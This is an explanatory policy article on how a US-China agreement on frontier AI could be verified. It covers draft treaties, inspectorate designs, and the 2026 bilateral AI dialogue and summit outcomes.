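The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives inspectors the most direct access. A council that starts with the United States and China would govern it, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, so the authorities would learn about many runs before they began. The draft gives special support to checks by the United States and China, so smaller members would probably have to rely more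 on the technical body's findings.

Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious about arrangements in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November 2026. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, visiting inspectors would belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and network taps or signing chips to the third. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

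### For and against a common inspectorate

The need to limit leaks favors a common inspectorate. Its staff could ask hundreds of follow-up questions inside the protected site and release one finding, whereas 50 national teams would each need their own answers. Staff could also combine records from several sites and investigate a suspicious result without revealing it to the operator's rivals.

Few countries could do this work alone. Even China lacks a clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Harack and colleagues write that international institutions are most useful when three or more states must follow a complicated procedure.

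An inspectorate's mistakes would affect everyone. An evader would need to fool only one organization, and a spy inside it could collect secrets from every operator. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power. Members that distrusted a finding would have trouble checking it, as governments do when they receive only the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions.

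There is political resistance too. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

A shared site with separate national teams would be a compromise. A permanent staff would guard the data, run the agreed program and count the answers it released. Each government could then run a few of its own programs, and more after a credible accusation. Small countries could form joint teams. This would preserve some independent analysis, at least for governments with the skills to write a program without seeing the data. Governments would still have to trust the staff to run their programs on the complete record.

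### What the United States and China have agreed

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, within their regular trade consultations. After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The quoted terms don't cover monitoring data.

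An incident alert would be almost the opposite of raw data, because the sender decides what happened and whether to report it. The receiving government would get the sender's conclusion without a record to check it against. In mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

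President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks. Trump said it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but that the two had not defined them, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these reported commitments covers power readings, chip telemetry or training records.

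That same week, the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A guarded cluster in a third country might need an exemption from such rules before Chinese analysts could run programs on its American chips.

The dialogue could still help the two countries prepare for verification. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington also use the talks to prepare verification measures. EconoTimes also reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested cooperation might begin with limited technical information that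 reveals nothing sensitive. He warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.
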